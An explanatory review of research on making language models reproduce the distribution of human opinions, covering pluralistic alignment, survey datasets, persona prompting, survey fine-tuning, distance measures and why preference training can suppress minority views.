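# Matching language models to human value distributions: the limits of prompting and the data-driven alternatives

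## What it means for a model to match a distribution of values

Large language models generate text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Researchers have begun to use them to guess how the public would answer a survey question and to simulate whole populations, and ordinary users ask them about contested matters such as religion or immigration. The shares of a population that hold each position on a contested question form its *value distribution*. A model meant to represent that population must reproduce those shares, which is much harder than producing the most common answer.

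*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) includes a cross-national survey question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. In its data, 41.2% of respondents in the United States chose the economy, as did 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. An assistant model from Anthropic gave that answer a probability of 1.35%. The model favored democracy, while most Russian respondents chose the economy. It also gave almost no probability to a view that two in five American respondents hold, and a test that looked only at the model's top answer would have missed this.

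### Three kinds of pluralism

*Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Most assistant models are trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects that this fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among people as noise. It argues that models should be pluralistic and distinguishes three meanings of the word. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

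*Overton pluralism*, named after the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, means that a model presents every reasonable view. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Asked about car-free streets, the model would set out the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving things alone. This suits advice but risks false balance, where a fringe view gets as much room as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, stating how much support each view has, which already requires knowing the value distribution.

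*Steerable pluralism* is the ability to take up a requested view. If the user asks the model to put people with limited mobility first, its answer on car-free streets should follow from that priority. Customised assistants need this ability, as do researchers who want a model to answer as a member of some group. A changed answer does not prove success, since the model may have moved toward a stereotype. Where survey data exist, Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring the distance between the model's answers and the group's real answers, with and without the instruction. They count the steering as faithful only to the extent that the instruction reduces this distance. From here on, *steerability* means faithfulness in this sense.

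A model with *distributional pluralism* is as likely to give each answer as the people it represents. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in those proportions when asked many times. *Distributional alignment* is how closely the model's proportions match the population's. Simulated polling needs this match because its purpose is to reproduce the distribution of opinion. The case for it in a general assistant is less clear. Sorensen and colleagues note that the model will often express a harmful opinion if that opinion is common, that some uses need tightly controlled behaviour rather than random variation, and that somebody has to decide whose distribution a product like ChatGPT should match. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) similarly presents its measurements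 as a probe for failures of representation, not as a score for developers to maximise.

A model can succeed at one of these aims and fail at the others. A fair-minded essay on car-free streets does not show what share of people hold each view, and a model that reproduces national shares exactly may still imitate a pensioner poorly. Most research addresses steerable and distributional pluralism, which account for 34 of the 38 entries in Wu and Bodhwani's table of studies.

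### The human answers

Every comparison needs a record of what people actually said. Most studies take theirs from a handful of large surveys.

The World Values Survey (WVS) asks about social, political, religious and cultural values across the world. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, the German social science archive. The wave closed with a final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and was planned to run until 2026. Much of the work on language models still uses the seventh wave, so some of the measured gap between a recent model and "human opinion" may reflect changes in opinion since the interviews. Durmus and colleagues combined 353 questions from the seventh wave with 2,203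 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys to create GlobalOpinionQA.

For the United States, the usual source is Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults who answer repeated polls, or waves. Pew has recruited a national sample for the panel about once a year since 2014, with extra recruitment of small groups in some years, according to one methodology statement (Pew Research Center, 2026). According to a second statement (Pew Research Center, 2026), 9,750 of the 11,184 sampled panelists answered a wave in May and June 2026, which had a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. The response rate is 3% after counting refusals at recruitment and later dropouts. Pew therefore weights respondents to correct for groups that answer less, and careful studies use the weighted answers to compute the share of people who give each answer.

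Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 of these polls, recording the share of each of 60 demographic groups that chose each answer. They found that models' default answers were about as far from US opinion as Democrats' answers are from Republicans' on climate change. Later papers often use the name OpinionQA for a subset of about 500 questions on which the groups disagree most. This subset is harder to match, and scores on it differ from scores on the full set.

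Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on Pew polls and tested them on 133 questions from the General Social Survey. That survey, which dates back to 1972, is a useful outside test because a different institution, the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, writes its questions and finds its respondents.

### Prompting and training

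A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the prompt, the text it receives. Methods for matching a population change either the weights or the prompt.

*Persona prompting* leaves the weights fixed and describes a person or group in the prompt. The description may be one line ("pretend you are a Democrat") or a paragraph. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, built personas of about 60 words from WVS records. One describes a 68-year-old Australian man who is strongly traditional, Roman Catholic, generally trusting of strangers and moderately active in his community. Some researchers also put human data in the prompt, such as a group's answer shares on five similar questions. Because the weights stay fixed, prompting takes little compute, works on models offered only through an online service, and lets researchers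 switch populations from one query to the next.

The alternative is *fine-tuning*, which continues training an existing model on new examples, adjusting its weights a little after each batch to bring its output closer to the desired output. In *survey fine-tuning*, the examples are human survey answers. Suh and colleagues give the model a group and a question, read the probabilities it assigns to the answer options, and adjust the weights to bring those probabilities closer to the actual shares of the group that chose each option. They describe fine-tuning as improving how the model uses a fixed prompt, whereas prompt design improves the information given to a fixed model.

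Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing power, so most of these experiments train a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) instead. The model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers. An adapter leaves a table W unchanged and learns two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W + BA. Suh and colleagues used thin tables eight numbers wide. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, the size in one of the models they trained, the adapter has 65,536 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. Adapters are also easy to swap. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) evaluates OpinionGPT, a system that keeps eleven adapters on one model, each trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of a particular group answer questions. These adapters also learn from human data, but from what people write rather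 than from their survey answers.

The choice of starting model matters for both methods. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. *Post-training*, the later rounds of instruction, preference and reinforcement training, turns it into an assistant. Human answers can also be used after the model has responded, through *rectification*. This method uses a small human sample to correct the estimate made from the model's answers, without changing the model itself.

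### Reading a distribution out of a model

A pollster counts one answer from each of many respondents, but it is less obvious what to count with a model. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the main options for measuring a model's distribution.

The oldest method is to read the probabilities of the answer tokens. Before a model writes its answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a small unit of text that is often a word or part of one. The researcher takes the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", ignores the rest, and rescales the four to add up to one. Santurkar and colleagues used this method and treated refusals separately. It needs only one pass per question and has no sampling noise, but it requires access to the probabilities and measures the model's answer before any reasoning. The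 probabilities also tend to be concentrated on one or two options. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes, in explaining its choice of another method, that they are usually much more concentrated than human opinion.

Repeated sampling is closer to what a pollster does, because the researcher has the model answer many times and counts the answers. Williams and colleagues drew 500 for each question. How much the answers vary depends on the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature 1 the draws follow the model's own probabilities, so for a one-token answer to a fixed prompt this method and the previous one agree in the long run. At temperature 0 the model always gives its top answer, so any spread must come from differences between prompts. Ziaei's main results are of that kind, with one answer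 for each pairing of a persona and a question. Meister and colleagues took a shortcut and had the model write 30 answers in a row in a single reply. That is a small sample, since even 30 draws from the true human distribution differ from it by 0.115 on average in *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

The researcher can also ask the model to state percentages, such as 25% for A and 20% for B. The model then describes a population instead of acting as a member of it. These percentages may be useful to a pollster, but they are weaker evidence about a simulation in which each person has to speak for themselves.

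These methods can give very different results. In a small experiment, Meister and colleagues gave a model the bias of a coin in the prompt and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities for heads and tails were far from that bias, but a written sequence of 30 flips came much closer, and so did a stated percentage. On survey questions too, models state distributions more accurately than they sample them. A low score on token probabilities can therefore mean that the model doesn't know the distribution, or only that its next-token probabilities don't reflect what it knows. Studies that read out distributions differently also measure different things.

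### The measures

Suppose a question has four ordered answers, from 1 ("a great deal") to 4 ("not at all"), and people choose them in the proportions 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%.

*Wasserstein-1 distance* (W1) is the least average distance that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If a model always answers 2, matching the human distribution requires moving 10% of its answers one step down to 1, 40% one step up to 3, and 10% two steps up to 4, so W1 is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7. W1 also equals the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals. After each of the first three options, the human totals are 10%, 50% and 90% and the model's are 0%, 100% and 100%, so the gaps are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, which also sum to 0.7.

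Santurkar and colleagues chose W1 because it respects the order of the answers. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that always answers "not at all". Total variation gives both models the maximum distance of 1, while W1 gives them distances of 1 and 3. When the options have no order, as in a choice among religions, W1 is meaningless, and total variation replaces it.

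The *spread ratio* is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the spreads match, 0 means the model always gives the same answer, and anything above 1 means the model exaggerates disagreement. At 0.5, the model's answers have a quarter of the variance of the human answers. The ratio should be read alongside W1 because it ignores where the answers lie. If people's answers split 10/20/30/40 percent across four ordered options and the model's split 40/30/20/10, the spread ratio is 1 but W1 is a full step.

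*Exact-match accuracy* is the share of simulated answers that match those of the real people being simulated. If the model has no information that distinguishes one respondent from another, its expected accuracy is the human share times the model's share for each option, summed over all options.

| Model's answers | Shares of 1/2/3/4 | W1 | Spread ratio | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
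| Always 2 | 0/100/0/0 | 0.70 | 0 | 40% |
| Half 2, half 3 | 0/50/50/0 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 40% |
| Exact human distribution | 10/40/40/10 | 0 | 1 | 34% |
| Uniform guessing | 25/25/25/25 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 25% |

The model that reproduces the population perfectly matches individuals only 34% of the time (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1²), while the model that always gives the same answer matches them 40% of the time. In general, expected accuracy is an average of the human shares weighted by the model's shares, so it is highest when the model always gives the most common answer. If a persona carries real information, the human shares become those of people who fit the persona, but accuracy is still highest when the model gives all of them their most common answer. This keeps the differences between types of people but loses those among people of the same type.

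Accuracy is still useful for some purposes, such as predicting a particular person's answers. Some papers use "accuracy" to mean something coarser, namely whether the model's top answer matches the group's top answer. Suh and colleagues reject that measure because it discards the distribution.

W1 can also favor a model that leaves out some people's answers, as the second row of the table shows. A model that answers only 2 and 3 has a lower W1 than uniform guessing, even though a fifth of the population chose the two ends of the scale. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that studies report separately whether any answer that real people give is missing from the model's responses.

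All of these measures use only the *marginal distribution*, the distribution of answers to a single question. But people's answers to different questions are often correlated. Suppose half the public supports each of two policies. The same half may support both, or each half may support a different one. The marginal distributions are identical in both cases, but the *correlation structure*, the pattern of which answers go together across questions, differs.

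Williams and colleagues test whether a model's answers to different questions are related in the same way as people's answers. They compute the average answer of each of ten demographic groups to each of 175 World Values Survey questions, then calculate for every pair of questions how closely the group averages rise and fall together. They do the same with the model's answers, correlate the two lists of pairwise figures, and calculate the typical size of the gaps between them. Each pairwise figure is based on only ten groups. The procedure measures how opinions vary together across groups, but it cannot show whether the same individuals hold them, because the model answers each question separately.

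### Reference points

A W1 of 0.3 is neither good nor bad until one knows what a trivial method would score on the same questions.

Uniform guessing gives every option an equal share and requires no knowledge. On the OpinionQA questions that Suh and colleagues used, it has a W1 of 0.178. A method that does no better has added nothing, however plausible its individual answers look. Always predicting the most common answer can score well on accuracy while matching the distribution poorly. In Meister and colleagues' tests, it had a total variation distance of about 0.71, against 0.363 for uniform guessing. On Ziaei's WVS data, giving every respondent the most common answer to the question yields 52.6% accuracy, and giving them the most common answer in their own country yields 63.2%, with a spread ratio of zero. The second figure is calculated from the test answers, so a real predictor could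 not count on reaching it, but it shows how accurate predictions can be when they contain no disagreement within any country.

Claims about subgroups need a stricter baseline, the average of the whole survey. A pollster who wants one group's views can already use the published figures for everyone, so a persona prompt is useful only if it comes closer to the group's answers than those figures do. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example in which two groups of equal size choose option A at rates of 80% and 20%, and a model reverses the two rates. The model's overall share is exactly right at 50%, but the total variation distance within each group is 0.6. Using the overall average for both groups would halve that error.

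The lower end of the scale is the distance between one human sample and another, since a repeat of the same poll would not give exactly the same shares. Suh and colleagues estimate this floor by redrawing respondents at random from the original survey 1,000 times and measuring how far each redrawn sample lies from the original. The average W1 is 0.031, but it depends heavily on group size. It is 0.012 for white respondents and 0.089 for Muslims, who made up 0.7% of one Pew wave. A model that is 0.09 away from the recorded answers of Muslim respondents may therefore be as close as a second poll would be, while the same distance for white respondents is too large to be sampling error.

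A model's match to the correlations between questions can be judged against similar low and high reference points. When Williams and colleagues shuffled the human group averages within each question, which destroys any link between questions, the match with the true correlation pattern fell to −0.004. Two random halves of the real survey matched each other at 0.999.

### Scales differ between papers

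Papers report W1 on different scales. Ziaei reports it in answer steps, so the maximum is 3 on a four-point question and 9 on a ten-point one. Williams and colleagues divide W1 by the length of the answer scale, so it always falls between 0 and 1. Santurkar and colleagues do the same and then subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better. The model in the example above that always answers 2 scores 0.70 on the first scale, 0.23 on the second and 0.77 on the third, where its score can look like a good match even though its answers have no spread. Durmus and colleagues use a different measure, derived from the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answers.

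The share of the gap that a method closes can be compared across papers. Suh and colleagues measure how much of the distance between a prompted model and the human floor disappears after training. If prompting gives a W1 of 0.70, training lowers it to 0.40 and the floor is 0.10, training has closed half the gap, whichever of these W1 scales the study uses.

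## Theory: why a prompt might fail to produce the right distribution

There are three theoretical reasons to expect a persona prompt to miss a population's value distribution. Preference training amplifies majority views, a persona does not determine how a person will answer, and a prompt can only draw on information already in the model's weights. Each argument holds under its own assumptions but proves less about real persona prompts than it seems to.

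### How preference training amplifies a majority

Developers usually turn human comparisons of answers into a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. This penalty is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For distributions p and q it is

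KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

summed over all possible answers y, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the whole objective for a given prompt as choosing p to maximise

E[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(p ‖ p₀).

Here p₀ is the base model's distribution, r(y) is the reward for answer y, and E is the average over answers drawn from p. A larger β means a weaker penalty. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the reciprocal.) If training could set every probability freely, the best choice would be

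p(y) = p₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose a base model splits evenly between two answers and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e, about 2.7, and the split becomes 73/27. At β = 20, the factor is e⁴, about 55, and the split becomes 98/2. Developers usually fit reward models so that the gap between two answers equals the log of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other, in which case a gap of 0.2 means that raters split only 55 to 45. The trained model would reproduce that split at β = 1 and exaggerate it at any larger β.

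The penalty does little to prevent this because it stays small even when the model drops an answer entirely. Going from 50/50 to 100/0 produces a KL divergence of only 0.69. At β = 20, the penalty is 0.69/20, or about 0.035, while the average reward rises by 0.1. More generally, Dierking and colleagues show that if every answer from one perspective earns at least Δ more reward than every answer from the other, training multiplies the odds in its favor by at least exp(βΔ), so the other perspective's probability approaches zero as β grows.

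The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the effect on a prompt that requests the minority view depends on how the reward model scores answers to that prompt. Suppose a persona leads the base model to give the minority answer 90% of the time. If the reward model still scores the majority answer 0.2 higher, the minority answer falls to 77% at β = 5 and to 14% at β = 20. If it instead scores the minority answer 0.2 higher because that answer stays in character, the minority answer rises to 99.8% at β = 20. The most common answer is then right for the group, but the one person in ten who disagrees is almost absent from the output. The base distribution is preserved only if the reward model scores the two answers equally.

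Theory does not settle which of these cases is typical. A reward model fitted to ordinary requests may not consistently score any option of a survey question above the others. Real training may also stop short of the optimum, and it changes weights that all prompts share, so a preference learned on one prompt can spread to others, which a prompt-by-prompt formula does not capture. Dierking and colleagues distinguish loss of steerability from *default collapse*, in which a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt names none. A model could favor one view by default and still adopt another on request, but they found both problems together in their training experiments, discussed later.

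### People who fit the same persona still disagree

Even a persona as detailed as those of Ziaei leaves most of a person out. Two devout 68-year-old Australians may well answer the same question differently. The *law of total variance* divides a population's variance into two parts:

Var(answer) = average variance within personas + variance of the persona averages.

Suppose the population from the previous section, whose answers on a four-point scale split 10/40/40/10, consists of two equally common types of people.

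| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 2 | 0.40 |
| Type B | 0% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.40 |
| Everyone | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.65 |

The variance within types is 0.40 and the variance between their averages is 0.25, for a total of 0.65. A model that makes its best single guess for each persona answers 2 for every A and 3 for every B. Its answers vary only between types, so their variance is 0.25 and the spread ratio is 0.62. A model that samples from the correct distribution for each persona reproduces the population's distribution, with a spread ratio of 1, but it matches 44% of individuals, compared with 60% for the first model.

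A model's best guesses are guaranteed to spread no wider than human answers only if each guess is the persona's average answer. If the model guesses each persona's most common answer instead, it can exaggerate disagreement. For example, if type A's answers split 40/30/30/0 across the scale and type B's split 0/30/30/40, the model would put all of type A at one end and all of type B at the other, for a spread ratio of 1.46. The model can therefore exaggerate the differences between groups even when it removes all disagreement within them.

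The basic training of a language model rewards it for predicting the full conditional distribution, meaning the spread of answers given the prompt, rather than a single best guess. A regression trained on squared error learns the average answer, but language models learn from *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to whatever came next. For type A, a model that predicts the true 20/60/20 has an average loss of 0.95. One that predicts 1/98/1 has a loss of 1.85, because two people in five give answers to which it assigned only 1% probability each. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, a model's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by exactly the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. The loss is therefore lowest when the two distributions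 match.

Whether the spread shrinks depends on the training objective and on how the researcher draws answers. Taking the top answer at temperature 0 reduces even a perfect conditional distribution to a single answer. Sampling at temperature 1 avoids this, but it gives the right spread only if the model's probabilities are right, and Ziaei found that it restored almost none of the spread in two models fine-tuned on survey answers. A base model learns its distribution from what people chose to write, which may not match what a representative sample would tell an interviewer.

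Drawing each answer separately also loses the correlations between answers. Suppose half the people who fit a persona support both of two policies and the other half support neither. Separate draws would make half the simulated people support exactly one policy, which none of the real people do. Avoiding this requires putting either a more detailed persona or the simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt.

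### What a prompt can draw out of fixed weights

Almost all current language models are *transformers*, in which layers of *attention* carry information between tokens. For each token, an attention head assigns the tokens available to it weights that add up to one, then outputs a weighted average of the information from those tokens. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) analysed the effect of putting extra material in front of an input.

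The extra material takes some of the attention and shrinks the other weights in proportion. If a head weights three words 60/30/10 and the prefix takes half the attention, the words are left with 30/15/5, still in the ratio 6:3:1. When a one-token prefix takes a share a of the attention, the head's output changes from t to

(1 − a) t + a v,

where v depends only on the prefix. The prefix can push the output in a fixed direction, but it cannot change how the head relates the remaining words to one another. Fine-tuning can. The limit applies even to *prefix-tuning*, in which an optimiser sets the vectors that every layer receives at the prefix positions, a more powerful method than choosing words.

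Petrov and colleagues tested this on a tiny transformer trained to sort digits in ascending order. Training all its weights further taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a tuned prefix scored 0%. They also trained a small model on four tasks: sorting in each direction, adding one and adding two. The inputs did not indicate which task applied, but a tuned prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix combined sorting with adding one at 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on counting how often each digit appeared, a task that needs new attention patterns. The number of trainable values does not explain this failure. In a four-layer model, a low-rank adapter reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%.

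The strict result covers a single attention layer. A prefix changes that layer's output and so affects attention in the next layer, though less freely than fine-tuning does. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly change attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. Petrov and colleagues at first called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. They changed "strictly" to "potentially" in the published version, which says that prompting methods may be unable to learn tasks that require new attention patterns. They leave open how far these limits apply to large models.

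Other proofs appear to show the opposite. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class when given a suitable prompt, although it also constructs datasets that a given one-layer transformer cannot learn through its prompt. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that universality proofs of this kind rely on specially designed weights, which do not behave like those of real pretrained models. Hsu and Lai (2026) avoid this reliance in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proving that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given the right prompt.

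Their construction shows why this result is of little practical use to a pollster. The prompt is a *soft prompt*, a list of vectors that need not correspond to any words. Each vector encodes an example input and the function's value there, and attention averages these values, giving more weight to examples near the new input. All the knowledge comes from the prompt, so a survey researcher would have to supply the population's answers at many points and let the model interpolate. The number of examples needed also grows quickly with the number of input dimensions. For functions without abrupt jumps in slope or value, the proved rate implies that halving the squared error takes about four times as many examples in two dimensions and 64 times as many in ten. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) adds, about an earlier proof, that a suitable prefix may exist even if no one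 can learn it in practice.

Persona prompts consist of real words. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats such prompts separately and proves that finding the best one of limited length is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. It also proves that a short prompt barely changes the average loss on a much longer answer, and that a prompt vastly longer than the answer can make a model respond identically to different queries. These results are compatible with the universality proofs, which use soft prompts or specially built transformers. They have little bearing on polling, because the theorems about length concern long answers and a survey answer is often a single letter. The difficulty of finding the best prompt also does not rule out finding a good one.

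Genewein and colleagues analyze a problem closer to that of matching value distributions. They treat an ideally trained model as a weighted mixture of predictors, one for each kind of source in its training data. A prompt is evidence that shifts the weights toward the sources likely to have produced it, so prompting can work when the target is a single source that the training covered. To test this, they trained small networks on sequences of flips from coins with random biases. A tuned soft prompt of six vectors made a transformer predict a coin with a bias of 0.2 as well as possible. No prompt did this for a target in which half the sequences came from a coin with bias 0.2 and half from one with bias 0.8. More evidence concentrates the mixture on one bias, so a prompt cannot keep it split between two. Changing the network's parameters can succeed on this target.

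A divided population resembles the two coins. A single prompt can still get one question right, since the pair of coins gives heads half the time, as a fair coin does, but it can fail over several answers. Suppose the prompt consists of ten heads and ten tails. The ideal model from this experiment then correctly gives heads a probability of 50%. After five more heads in a row, the coin is almost certainly the one with bias 0.8, so the right prediction is 80%, but the prompted model predicts 59%. Similarly, one prompt for a whole country could produce the right marginal distribution without making any simulated respondent's answers consistent with each other. Prompting separately for each type of person and pooling the results avoids this, provided that the model can simulate each type accurately and the researcher knows how common it is.

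If the training data contained nothing like a group's way of answering, a prompt could not select it, even in an ideal model. Genewein and colleagues note that this is hard to judge for the largest models, because nobody knows their training distribution explicitly. Giving an opinion on marriage is also not a new skill for these models, unlike sorting backwards for the tiny transformer. The expressiveness results therefore give weak reason to expect persona prompts to fail in general, and somewhat more reason to doubt them for groups that rarely appear in text. Prompts may also fail for reasons other than missing knowledge, since Meister and colleagues found that models can state distributions more accurately than they sample from them.

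### Which training objectives lead to the human distribution

Fine-tuning can change the weights, but it will move the model toward the human distribution only if that distribution is the optimum of the training objective. This is true of the *forward KL divergence*, KL(human ‖ model), which Suh and colleagues use for survey fine-tuning. It averages over the answers people give, so it penalizes a model heavily for leaving any of them out. For type A above, it is 0 for a model that answers 20/60/20, 0.90 for one that answers 1/98/1, and infinite for one that always answers 2. The reverse, KL(model ‖ human), averages over the model's own answers and is only 0.51 for a model that always answers 2. Both versions are zero only at a perfect match, but they favor different compromises when a model cannot reach one. The KL penalty in preference training also puts the model first, which is why a model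 can stop giving some answers and incur only a small penalty.

| Training signal for type A | Optimal shares of 1/2/3 |
|---|---|
| Human answer shares, with forward KL | 20/60/20 |
| Every respondent's answer, with cross-entropy | 20/60/20 |
| Only the most common answer, with cross-entropy | 0/100/0 |
| Reward for matching a respondent | 0/100/0 |
| The same reward with a KL penalty, β = 5, from a base that was already correct | 4/92/4 |

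Cross-entropy on individual answers differs from forward KL only by a constant, so it has the same optimum. The equivalence holds only if the same prompt recurs with different people's answers in their true proportions. If every persona is unique, each training prompt has one answer, and a model with enough capacity can minimise its training loss by memorising that answer with full confidence. Keeping only a group's most common answer removes the disagreement from the data. When Suh and colleagues trained a model this way, its W1 on OpinionQA was 0.163, barely better than uniform guessing at 0.178. Repeating each answer in proportion to its frequency lowered W1 to 0.107, and training directly on the answer shares lowered it to 0.106.

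Always giving the most common answer earns the highest accuracy reward, so this reward does not train a model to reproduce the spread of human answers. Accuracy fails as a measure of spread for the same reason. The last row of the table shows that an accuracy reward can damage a model that started with the right distribution.

Dierking and colleagues propose a second penalty for developers who want to keep a reward. The penalty is 1/η times the KL divergence between the model's shares of each perspective and a target distribution, so a smaller η holds the model closer to the target. In the earlier example, with an even base, a reward gap of 0.2 and a target of 50/50, setting η = 5 gives a split of 69/31 at β = 20, compared with 98/2 under ordinary preference training. At that η, the split never passes 73/27, however large β becomes. Within each perspective, the relative probabilities of answers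 are the same as under ordinary preference training. The developer still has to supply the target, which requires human data if it is meant to represent a real population.

These optima assume a model that can set the probabilities for each prompt independently. A real model has to generalise from the questions in its training data to new ones, and no objective guarantees that it will. Forward KL also compares distributions one question at a time, so a model can score perfectly on every question and still get the correlations between answers to different questions wrong.

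## Survey comparisons of demographic persona prompts

Researchers measure how inaccurate persona prompts are in practice by asking a model the questions from a completed survey and comparing its answers with the human respondents' answers. The prompts in this section describe people by demographic facts such as age, education, income, religion and political party. Prompts built from a person's values are a separate method.

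### Early results

The first hopeful result came from US elections. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) turned the records of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, into short first-person backstories. GPT-3, a base model from 2020, then completed a sentence saying how each person had voted. The votes it predicted for this "silicon sample", as the paper called the simulated respondents, correlated with the respondents' own at 0.90 to 0.94 in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections. Vote choice suits the method unusually well because the backstories included each person's party and ideology, which are enough to predict how most Americans vote.

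Opinion questions were harder. When Santurkar and colleagues prompted the original GPT-3 base model to answer as a conservative, it scored 0.845 on their scale, where 1 is a perfect match. The later assistant model text-davinci-003 scored 0.748. A model that spreads its answers fairly evenly will score well against any divided group, so the base model's higher score does not show that it contained more information about conservatives. Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3, scored 0.836 on the same test.

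Two studies tested prompts that name a country. Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from a particular country would answer. Its answers moved toward that country's but sometimes reflected stereotypes. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2024) compared five GPT models with national survey data and found that their default answers resembled the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought GPT-4 and its two successors closer to the survey answers for 71% to 81% of countries and territories, but did not help for the rest.

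Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT take on personas and rate social groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm. The average ratings fell within one standard deviation of the human averages, a wide margin. But according to a summary in *AI-generated survey data*, 48% of the regression coefficients, which measure how traits such as age or party relate to the ratings, differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. The ratings also varied so little that a researcher who used them to plan a survey would recruit roughly a tenth of the respondents needed. The results also changed with the wording of the prompt and with updates to the model.

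### Whether the description helps

A persona prompt should at least beat the same prompt without the persona. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, using 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and about 2,350 usable respondents per model. Each persona listed up to eight facts about the respondent: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity.

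| Share of answers that match the respondent's | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| Random guessing | 27.3% | n/a |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The personas had little effect on most questions and a large effect on a few. They also raised accuracy for some groups and lowered it for others. For example, Llama's accuracy rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for respondents on low incomes but fell from 37.9% to 36.7% for the much larger group on medium incomes. Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The study scores only individual matches, so it does not show whether the personas improved the overall distribution.

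Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) compared distributions in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* and found that prompts with personas came closer to the human distribution than prompts without them. They tested six Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on two surveys from the United States and two from Germany. From each survey they took the ten questions on which people disagreed most and the ten on which they disagreed least. Persona prompts came closest on the questions with the most disagreement. Without personas, the models did better where people agreed. By contrast, studies of annotators, people who label texts, had suggested that personas work best when people agree.

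Each of these personas listed five attributes, chosen separately for every target question from a survey's hundreds of variables, many of which measure attitudes or habits rather than demographics. Choosing the five variables most correlated with the target question in the survey data worked best, and letting the language model choose worked worse. Even the largest Llama model named the same attribute as most important in only 58% of repeated runs. A fixed list of demographic facts may carry too little information. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that persona variables usually explain less than a tenth of the variation in annotators' judgments.

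The gain on contested questions may also come from varying the prompt. Without a persona, every run uses the same prompt, and an assistant model tends to repeat the same answer. The resulting distribution is close to the human one when most people agree but far from it when they don't. Personas can spread the answers out even if the model matches those answers to the wrong demographic groups.

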